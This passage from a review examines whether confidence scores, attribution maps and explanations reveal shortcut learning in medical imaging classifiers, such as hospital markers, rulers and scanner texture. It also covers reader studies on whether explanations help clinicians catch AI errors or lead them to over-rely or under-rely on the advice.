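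Confidence scores may not fall when degraded images make a model less accurate, which would limit their use as a warning. Liu and colleagues tested 40 AI models that answer questions about images. Ten were specialised for medicine, and the rest were general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer over ten attempts. As image quality fell, accuracy dropped by an average of 3 percentage points over the two severity levels, but confidence did not fall to match. This is a reason to test whether the same happens in dedicated classifiers, but it isn't evidence that it does, because these models work differently.

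In a fairer test, radiologists would first sort the degraded images by whether they can still read them. The classifier should keep its correct predictions on the readable images and flag the others as needing a new image, and the tester should count how often it flags them. Liu and colleagues had three radiologists discard images in which the fault had destroyed the features needed for an answer. That was sensible for measuring accuracy, but a tester would need those images to check whether the classifier flags them.

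## Whether the checks reveal a model that relies on the wrong cue

A classifier that relies on a printed stamp can pass a degradation test, but many researchers expect attribution maps to reveal this reliance. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, write that explanations allow physicians to "detect reliance on artifacts or institutional biases". To test this claim, researchers need classifiers with a known fault. Some of these faults arose by accident and were found through several kinds of evidence, while researchers planted others on purpose.

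### Hospital markers in pneumonia classifiers

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a classifier on chest radiographs from two US institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's radiographs and 1.2% of NIH's. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.931 on new radiographs from both institutions together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on NIH's when each was tested separately. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined set. Much of the classifier's performance on the combined set could therefore have come from recognising the hospital.

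The heat maps in this study come from a different network, which the team trained to identify the hospital. It was correct for more than 99.9% of radiographs from the two institutions. Some of its maps peaked on a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to tell left from right, and these markers differed between hospitals. The maps suggested a physical cue the network might be using, but they also made the problem look simpler than it was, because the team had subtracted each map's average to highlight the strongest regions. Before that subtraction, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify an NIH radiograph with at least 95% certainty. The cells' areas overlap, so this count may overstate how widely the evidence was spread. Even so, the network could probably still have identified the hospital if the marker had been painted out.

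*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a network's ability to recognise a hospital does not prove that a pneumonia classifier uses this information. Zech and colleagues tested whether one does by assembling training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both institutions had the same rate, AUROC was 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 on radiographs from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of that fall is uncertain. The internal rise is strong evidence, obtained without heat maps, that the classifier exploited the difference between hospitals.

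### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, many developers took radiographs of COVID-19 patients from one source and of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers on data collected this way, which lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from elsewhere.

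To find out why, they computed maps with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images, here radiographs of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted left–right markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm.

They then tested two of these suspected cues by editing images. In one test, they swapped the markers between a radiograph of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. They measured the effect in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the classifier's score. The negative patient's log-odds rose by 13.85, enough to raise a score from 0.001 to 0.999, and the positive patient's fell by 5.63. Pasting anything into a radiograph might change the score, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these raised the negative patient's score more than the marker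 did, and none lowered the positive patient's score more than the marker did.

The second suspected cue was the position of the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the log-odds by 6.57, again more than all but four of 1,000 random patches did. The diaphragm and the outline of the heart were not tested this way. They are suspected because the maps highlight them and radiologists do not routinely look there for COVID-19.

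DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the density of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but they often added or removed markers and altered the image borders too. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class.

Maps contributed more here than in the pneumonia study because they came from the suspect classifiers themselves and pointed to cues that editing then confirmed. However, the conditions were favourable because the markers were compact, visible and easy for anyone to recognise as irrelevant to the disease.

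### Rulers beside skin lesions

*CAMEO* explains that clinicians measure the skin lesions that worry them, so a ruler in a photograph is associated with cancer. The ruler dominated the project's attribution maps until the developers suppressed it.

An attribution map that highlights a ruler gives reason to suspect that the classifier relies on it, but doesn't prove it. *CAMEO* describes rulers as high-contrast structures that attract attribution methods as well as classifiers, and some methods highlight sharp edges even when a network's weights are random. *CAMEO* also cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues, who trained a classifier on photographs with the lesion erased. The classifier still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists. The rest of the photograph must therefore predict the diagnosis, but a classifier trained on whole photographs might not use it. Even if it does,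 the cue might be skin tone, or the dark ring that some dermatoscopes leave in the corners, rather than the ruler. To confirm that a classifier relies on rulers, a tester would have to remove them from photographs of cancers, or add them to photographs of harmless moles, and measure the change in score.

### A planted tag, stripe and blur

When researchers plant the cue themselves, they know the right answer in advance. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background) in hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. The networks for hand radiographs sorted children into five stages of development, and the cue appeared only in training images from the pre-puberty stage.

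The team then checked whether each network had learned the shortcut. They added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched whichever cue was added.

Finally, they compared maps using the structural similarity index, on which identical maps score 1. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map for a faulty network highlights only the cue. The table gives the results for hand radiographs.

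| Maps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in image: faulty network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag in image: normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No tag in image: faulty and normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur in image: faulty network and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
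| No blur in image: faulty and normal network | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All four methods did fairly well when the tag was in the image and the tester knew to look for it. Scores on knee radiographs were lower, from 0.47 to 0.76. But maps from normal networks, which did not rely on the tag, also resembled the ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can raise false alarms, though shared blank areas may account for some of the similarity. Scores for faulty and normal networks differed by only 0.09 for the input gradient and 0.21 for Integrated Gradients.

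The methods did badly on the blurred background even when the tester knew about it. This result is not exactly comparable with the result for the tag, because the ideal map for blur covers the whole background, which makes it harder to match.

The team represented an unknown cue with images that did not contain it, and a map of such an image cannot highlight the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates this with a network that recognised sheep by a planted patch. When the network misclassified a photograph without the patch, Grad-CAM could not show why. Similarly, if a classifier that relies on the PORTABLE stamp misses pneumonia at a hospital whose images lack the stamp, the map cannot highlight it.

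Odd maps of ordinary images might still reveal a faulty network. In the table, three of the four methods produced different maps for faulty and normal networks when the tag was absent, with similarities below 0.4. That would not help a developer much, because she has no normal network for comparison. Two normal networks can also produce very different maps, as Arun and colleagues found with SmoothGrad. Adebayo and colleagues do not report how similar their normal networks' maps were to one another.

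This is a strict definition of an unknown cue. A developer who had never thought about tags might still look at maps of radiographs that contain them and notice that the tags are highlighted, much as happened with the COVID-19 markers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task.

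In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The median rating for a faulty classifier was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation, whether or not participants were warned about possible shortcuts. Only the group given both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the tester has chosen, rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes in the radiograph networks when the team tested for them, but it was less effective at detecting the blur.

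### Planted triggers and hospital tokens

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, applied the idea to COVID-19 radiographs. They trained an ordinary classifier, then retrained it on data in which a small patch, the trigger, went with a label they had chosen. Some triggers were fixed, while others varied between images to imitate the variety of real artefacts. The team then generated maps for images with triggers and scored them on nine measures, including how well they located the patch. Because the team had placed the trigger, nobody had to outline it by hand. This is useful because only eight of the 55 applications of explanation methods to COVID-19 imaging that they reviewed had included an evaluation by human experts.

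The design tests whether a map can find a compact cue that is present in the image. A high score would not show that the method can also find a cue without clear edges, and it might not even show that the method responds to what the network learned. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that artificial lesions in medical images can make explanation methods look better than they are if the lesions stand out visually, because some methods favour conspicuous structures whether or not they help with the task. A planted cue that blends into its surroundings would be a fairer test.

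*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a test for classifiers that use both a chest radiograph and text. It measures how much of a prediction comes from the image, the text and the two in combination, rather than which pixels mattered, and flags cases where the split is unusual. Text dominated with a 71.7% share until the researchers planted a hospital token in the images, after which the image's average share rose to 77.7%. The method flagged every image shortcut tested and raised no false alarms on clean cases. But each group had at most 10 radiograph cases, and a method that misses about a quarter of shortcuts in the long run could still detect 10 out of 10. The method also needs a set of normal cases for reference, and a shortcut that affected all of them would look normal.

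### Cues without a telling location

An attribution map can only show where evidence lies, so it is little help when the cue is spread across the whole image. Suppose a scanner's faint texture adds 5 to a classifier's raw score, spread evenly over all 50,176 pixels, while a patch of pneumonia adds 1, concentrated in 500 pixels. The texture adds about 0.0001 per pixel, and the pneumonia adds 0.002 per pixel within its patch. The map shows a bright spot on the lung, about 20 times as intense as its surroundings, although the texture contributed five times as much to the score as the pneumonia did.

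Cues like this occur in practice. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell radiographs taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The emergency department's machines came from a different manufacturer, and the hospital's archive stored their images with inverted colours, so air appeared white. The researchers realised this only after looking through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a pneumonia classifier could have improved its predictions by using the difference between the images.

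*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such cues in the data instead of in a finished classifier. It uses networks designed to detect one particular shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative radiographs, the dataset contains that shortcut. The COVIDx collection had both shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. The method can find only the cues that someone thought to test, and finding one does not show that a given classifier relies on it.

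A cue inside the lesion or organ is just as hard to recognise. If a network identifies the scanner from the grain of the tissue, and relies most on the grain within a tumour, its map will highlight the tumour, and a radiologist would approve of the map even though the network is relying on a scanner cue. A chest drain is easier to see, but it often lies close to the pneumothorax it treats, and a coarse map may not separate the two.

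Some cues are also invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images when experts see no sign of it. It compares a disease classifier's maps with maps from networks that predict sex or race. If the maps highlight the same regions, the disease classifier may be using demographic information. But the maps could also overlap when it isn't, because one part of the brain could carry signs of both sex and disease.

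Averaging attribution maps over many images reveals a compact cue, such as a marker, if it is always in the same corner, but not if its position varies between images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) therefore computes a separate map for each image and groups similar patterns.

### Measuring attribution outside the body

Nothing outside the patient's body can be a sign of disease, so attribution there should be a warning. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, turned this idea into a number for a classifier of children's chest radiographs. If aᵤ is the attribution of pixel u, then:

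F_out = (sum of |aᵤ| over pixels outside the body) / (sum of |aᵤ| over all pixels)

A program finds the body by separating bright from dark pixels and keeping the largest connected bright area. On average, 17.0% of the attribution fell outside the body in radiographs that the classifier called normal, and 34.5% in those it called pneumonia. The classifier's average confidence in the pneumonia cases was 0.997. Vangala and colleagues do not use these figures to argue for or against the classifier's validity, and there are good reasons for caution.

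If the body fills 65% of the image, an uninformative map that spreads attribution evenly would still put 35% of it outside the body, almost exactly the figure for pneumonia. The share of attribution outside the body therefore needs to be compared with the share of the image outside the body. The body outline may also be wrong. Healthy lungs look dark on a radiograph, and the published definition of the outline does not mention filling dark gaps in the bright area, so attribution on the lungs could count as outside the body.

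The measure would catch a classifier that relies on a stamp in an empty corner, if the map is faithful. It would miss reliance on a drain, a pacemaker wire, a stamp printed over the shoulder or any texture within the body. The same dataset has a shortcut that the measure would miss. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model on properties of the image files, such as dimensions, size and compression settings, without any pixel data. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 within the training images and 0.496, or chance, on the official test images. Compression leaves traces throughout an image, so a network could use them without favouring the area outside the body. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the image classifiers used these traces.

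*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) used a similar measure to look for memorisation in brain tumour classifiers. Some test scans had leaked into the training data. The paper argues that a network that had memorised these scans would not need anatomy to classify them, so more of the attribution should fall outside the brain. The share outside the brain was 29.1% for leaked scans and 28.1% for clean ones, which the paper counts as evidence against memorisation. But a network could also recognise a memorised scan by the shape of the brain, which the measure would not detect.

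### Testing the suspected cue directly

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that maps show where a model attended but cannot establish causation. Editing the image, which is a perturbation test with a specific target, can establish it, at least for the edited cue. In the invented PORTABLE case, painting out the stamp shows whether the model's output depends on it, which a map highlighting that corner does not.

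An edit that leaves the score unchanged is harder to interpret. If a pneumonia classifier can recognise NIH radiographs from most parts of the image, removing the metal marker may not change the score, because other traces of the hospital remain. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on the hospital. An edit can also change the score only because it leaves an unnatural patch, so random patches of the same size, as in the COVID-19 study, are a valuable control.

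Cooke and colleagues reversed the procedure by adding disease. They used a generator, RoentMod, to insert a chosen abnormality into a radiograph that had no findings, then measured how a classifier's scores changed for that abnormality and for others. If inserting one disease also raises the score for a second disease that isn't there, the classifier may be using the first as a shortcut to the second. Because diseases often occur together, the team compared the score changes with how often radiologists saw both findings in the edited images. They also discarded edits that readers judged unrealistic or that contained an unintended abnormality. Researchers can use this test without suspecting a particular marker beforehand, but it covers only the abnormalities that the generator can draw.

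Swapping the background tests whether a classifier relies on anything around the lesion. *CAMEO* keeps the lesion and replaces the surrounding skin with synthetic skin of another tone. A classifier that relies on the lesion should give the same diagnosis. Retraining on images with swapped backgrounds reduced background-driven errors nearly fourfold without lowering accuracy. Random backgrounds also worked, so the benefit came from breaking the link between background and diagnosis, not from the realistic skin tones. An earlier version of *CAMEO* with untextured backgrounds made the classifier much less robust. A background swap cannot reveal a cue inside the lesion, and the method depends on attribution maps to find the lesion's edge.

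Subgroup analysis requires no image editing, because the tester divides the patients by whether the cue is present and measures performance in each group. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a pneumothorax classifier had an AUROC of 0.940 on radiographs with chest drains and 0.770 on those without. The second figure is more relevant to undiagnosed patients. The gap alone does not prove that the classifier relies on drains, because patients with and without them may differ in other ways, such as the size of the pneumothorax. Someone also has to record which images contain a drain. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) offers one way to find groups worth checking. It reports that when a model separated normal from abnormal chest radiographs, one of the most influential concepts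 was "wiring", which corresponded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

Scanner texture is present in every image and hard to edit out, so the cleanest test for reliance on it is to image the same tissue on different machines. This is feasible in pathology, where a laboratory can scan one slide twice, but a second radiograph exposes the patient to more radiation. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* rates such comparisons as stronger evidence than showing that a model can recognise the scanner. It also describes PathoROB, a test of 20 large pathology networks on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several networks grouped patches more by centre than by tissue type. When the researchers deliberately linked centres to diagnoses, networks with more access to these technical cues made more errors.

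## Experiments on whether maps help clinicians notice errors

The researchers who used maps to find markers and rulers were looking for faults and could edit images to confirm them, but a doctor sees a map briefly, next to one patient's image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* argues that doctors should treat a correct answer as a red flag if the classifier focused on the wrong part of the image, and that explanations can keep them from blindly trusting a classifier or reflexively dismissing it. Researchers test whether maps have this effect by having clinicians read images with and without them.

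### What to compare and what to measure

A map comes with a prediction, and the prediction alone can change a doctor's mind. To measure what the map adds, an experiment has to compare doctors who see both with doctors who see only the prediction. If the comparison group sees neither, the measured difference also includes the prediction's effect.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) had 116 clinicians tell melanomas from harmless moles in three phases. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis, and 73.2% with the diagnosis and an explanation. Accuracy was therefore 6.1 points higher with the diagnosis alone. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34).

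Many studies ask doctors whether they trust the system more. A systematic review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found that explanations were associated with higher reported trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt simulated cancer staging tools that provided explanations. But a map that persuaded every doctor to accept every prediction would score very well on trust and still do harm whenever the classifier was wrong. In the melanoma study, trust rose more when the system's explanation overlapped with the clinician's own, so trust partly reflected how plausible the explanation seemed to the clinician.

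Accuracy can also be a misleading measure if the advice is always correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians reviewed eight chest radiographs and received only correct advice, with or without marks showing where the condition was. The marks helped physicians who were not radiologists. In this design, however, anything that makes physicians agree more with the advice will raise their accuracy.

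An experiment on noticing errors has to include wrong predictions and separately count over-reliance, where clinicians follow a wrong prediction, and under-reliance, where they reject a correct one. A useful map should lower clinicians' agreement with wrong predictions without lowering their agreement with correct ones.

### Models with a deliberate bias

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a direct test in *JAMA* in 2023. They showed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes. According to The Hospitalist, the team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see model predictions with image-based explanations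 and 231 to see them without. Physician's Weekly (2023) reported that the team left predictions out of two of the nine cases to measure how well clinicians did alone.

Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model with a systematic bias. Unaided clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The table shows the changes from that baseline, in percentage points, as reported by Healthcare Dive.

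| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.0 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, much more than the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, and that difference was not statistically significant. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the maps visibly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

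To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to notice that the colour lies on bone, realise that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, infer that the model may be responding to age, and disregard the model's prediction. The experiment does not show which of these steps the clinicians failed at, and they may have paid the maps little attention.

### Heat maps for skin and eye disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting a prediction: with a confidence score only, with a Grad-CAM map, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation from a large language model. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas. The classifier was right about 10 photographs and wrong about two. Unaided, the participants were right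 69.7% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Grad-CAM made very little difference in either column. The other two kinds of explanation made people follow the classifier more, whether it was right or wrong. The written explanation comes out best overall mainly because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong. If *a* is the share of correct predictions, then:

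overall change = a × (gain when right) − (1 − a) × (loss when wrong)

With *a* at 10/12, the written explanation gives 11.2 − 3.5 = 7.7. If the classifier were right only half the time and people reacted the same way, the result would be 6.7 − 10.6 = −3.9, the worst of the four. The average from a reader study therefore depends heavily on how many wrong predictions the researchers included.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. Wrong predictions from the classifier hardly changed their accuracy. This may be largely because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had few correct answers to lose. Xu and colleagues conclude instead that expertise protected the physicians. The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred to the classifier more,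 is better evidence that expertise matters.

Judging by the same figures, the physicians often seem to have relied on the classifier too little. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. The classifier was right in about 79% of cases, so they often listed its correct answer second or third, or left it out.

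The work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reported that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the 2025 version, they did 8.1 points better with the prediction alone than with the written explanation, but the difference was not significant. The physicians' confidence rose significantly only with Grad-CAM and the written explanation, so a survey of confidence would have favoured two designs that made them no more accurate than the prediction alone.

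Heat maps did better in an older experiment on retinal photographs. In *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) asked ophthalmologists to grade diabetic retinopathy unaided, with the model's grades, or with the grades and a map made by Integrated Gradients. According to Ophthalmology 360, readers recognised 79% of cases of moderate or worse disease unaided and 88% with the grades, and adding the map raised this only to 89%.

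The map seemed to matter much more on another measure, accuracy on photographs with disease. Ophthalmology 360's *More on Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* gives readers' accuracy on these photographs as 48% alone, 50% with grades, and 62% with grades and the map. The model alone scored 58%. Retina specialists with assistance did better than the model, so they must have corrected some of its errors. But readers with assistance were less accurate on photographs of healthy eyes, as the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes. Because even a healthy retina's map can have a vivid hot spot, the map may have made readers more willing to diagnose disease in general, which would improve accuracy only on diseased eyes.

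### Overlays that point to a lesion

In some experiments, "explanation" means a box or mark around an abnormality. Such an overlay shows where the disease is but does not necessarily explain a classifier's score.

In a randomised experiment from 2024, 220 US physicians each read eight chest radiograph cases with advice from a supposed AI assistant. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Half of the design used local explanations, which were boxes around the relevant part of the radiograph. The other half used global explanations, which set the patient's radiograph beside a typical example of the suggested disease. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds by hand, so no explanation came from a real classifier.

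When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with example images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also accepted the advice faster with boxes, whether it was right or wrong, although they did not rate it as more useful. The boxes seem to have encouraged physicians to accept the advice without much checking.

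The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation. It also didn't measure how physicians would have done on the same cases without advice. Some might have made the same mistakes unaided, so the low accuracy with wrong advice may overstate how much they over-relied on it.

A study of brain scans did include the missing group. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) described the experiment. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reported on the trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which found benefits from visual annotations. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers looked for bleeding in the head CT scans of 50 patients. Each reader saw every case in three separate sessions: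 without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The predictions were right in 80% of cases.

The main result was an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.49 to 2.28. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A reader who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4, and multiplying by 1.84 gives 7.36, which is about 88%. But this ratio compares correct, annotated advice with no AI. It doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations, because it includes the effect of the prediction and leaves out the cases where the prediction was wrong.

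Gaube and colleagues found less under-reliance and better performance with annotations, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. Readers also rated annotated advice slightly more useful than plain advice. A mark on a faint bleed gives doubtful readers something to check, which may be why they accept advice they would otherwise have rejected.

### Explained melanoma advice

The system in the 2023 melanoma study was trained on dermatologists' explanations, so it could name the features that suggested melanoma and outline where it had found them. This is more specific than a heat map, because the clinician learns what the system detected as well as where.

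Agreement with the system rose from 77.1% to 79.5% when clinicians saw the explanations, a small but statistically significant increase. When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, but this increase was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points). The results don't establish that explanations increased over-reliance, but they provide no evidence that explanations helped clinicians notice errors.

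In a later experiment, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images, first with the classifier's predictions alone and then with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Both phases used the same images, so part of the gain could have come from seeing them a second time. A control group that saw the predictions alone both times would have shown how much.

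The team also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. With plain predictions, their gaze settled on an average of 14.2 points per image when they agreed with the system and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. In both phases, the dermatologists looked at about a third more points when they disagreed, so the explanations did not noticeably increase this difference. The extra looking does not show that they were reacting to errors, because people disagree more about difficult lesions.

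### Why the results differ

The table gives the difference that an explanation made to accuracy, in percentage points, in three experiments that separated good advice from bad.

| | Compared with | Correct or standard advice | Wrong or biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, image-based explanations | Prediction only | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, Grad-CAM, lay people | Prediction only | +0.9 | −0.7 |
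| Boxes on chest radiographs | Example images | +7.5 | −2.5 |

The only large number is for boxes on correct advice. A reader can judge the evidence inside a box around a fracture for herself, but to use a map of what drove a classifier, she has to judge the classifier, which few doctors have practice doing. The boxes also had an advantage because radiologists had placed them carefully, while real maps are often coarse or misplaced. None of the differences in the last column is clear evidence that explanations protect readers from bad advice.

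A plausible attribution map can make an error harder to notice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that when an AI was wrong, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. When the AI was right, explanations with many mistakes lowered people's performance. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia and its map highlights a real patch of white lung, but the cause is heart failure. The doctor may accept the diagnosis because the patch is real. Other errors don't show up in the map. In Zhang and colleagues' altered radiographs, predictions reversed but the maps stayed much the same.

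Clinicians' expertise has no consistent effect on how much explanations help them. Marks on chest radiographs helped non-radiologists more than radiologists when all the advice was correct. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience gained slightly more from explanations, with a correlation of 0.2, but the eye-tracking study found no such relationship. In the 2024 chest radiograph experiment, correct boxes helped radiologists when the assistant's reported confidence was low and helped other physicians when it was high. Experts may be better at checking a low-confidence suggestion, while others may need a high-confidence one before they act, but this is a guess based on one interaction effect in one experiment.

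Average results also obscure large differences between clinicians. In the eye-tracking study, 34 dermatologists improved with explanations, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had clinicians estimate the age of a pregnancy from images, and some did worse once they saw explanations.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

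Doctors can make more errors by rejecting a classifier's correct predictions than by accepting its wrong ones, although concern about explanations has centred on the latter. Suppose a classifier reads 100 scans and is right about 80. A doctor who rejects 15% of the correct predictions makes 12 errors. If she also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, she makes 8 more. She is much more likely to err on a scan when the prediction is wrong, but most of her errors come from under-reliance, or rejecting correct predictions, because correct predictions are more common.

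Gaube and colleagues found that under-reliance on AI advice in reading brain scans was associated with high uncertainty and reduced accuracy more than over-reliance did. *Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar result from simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRI and spinal X-rays. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Advice raised accuracy by only 2 points on average, appropriate reliance was well below 50%, and participants ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

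An experiment with radiologists suggests how this happens. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information compared with their own and didn't account for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and a classifier both respond to the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. The economists who ran the experiment concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI help.

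Annotations that make doctors accept more advice can therefore be worthwhile as a reading aid with an accurate classifier, even if they never expose an error. This does not show that doctors will catch a classifier's mistakes by looking at its maps. With a biased model, like the one in the *JAMA* experiment, greater acceptance would do harm.

Asking clinicians for a diagnosis before showing them the classifier's prediction might help them notice errors, and Xu and colleagues recommend it. They had some participants commit to a diagnosis first and showed others the prediction first. Among physicians given written explanations, seeing the prediction first raised by 19 points the share who were right only when the classifier was right. However, once both groups had considered the same information, their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The share who were right only when the classifier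 was right is also a crude measure of deference, because each participant saw only about two wrong predictions, and a weak reader could miss both without being influenced by the classifier.

### What a reader study leaves out

Reader studies usually contain far more disease than a clinic does, because researchers need enough diseased cases to measure sensitivity. Half of the moles in the lay experiment were melanomas. When disease is this common, a gain in sensitivity can seem to justify a loss of specificity that it would not justify in a clinic. A head CT study by Novak et al. (2026) shows this for a commercial tool that marks abnormalities with an overlay. Thirty readers interpreted 150 scans, 98 of them with critical abnormalities, first alone and then with the tool. Sensitivity rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, while specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. The table applies those changes to 1,000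 scans at two rates of disease.

| Per 1,000 scans | 65% abnormal, as in the study | 5% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Extra abnormal scans detected | 45 | 3 |
| Extra false alarms | 19 | 53 |

The calculation assumes that readers would behave the same way at both rates, but someone who expects disease in most scans may look for it differently from someone who expects it in a few. The study also had no group that saw the tool's findings without the overlay, so it can't show what the overlay contributed.

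Wrong advice is also more common in these experiments, at roughly one case in six to one in four, than it would be in a clinic with an accurate classifier. Clinicians who see an error every few minutes have reason to stay alert. In that clinic, they might go days without seeing one and become less attentive. If so, reader studies underestimate over-reliance.

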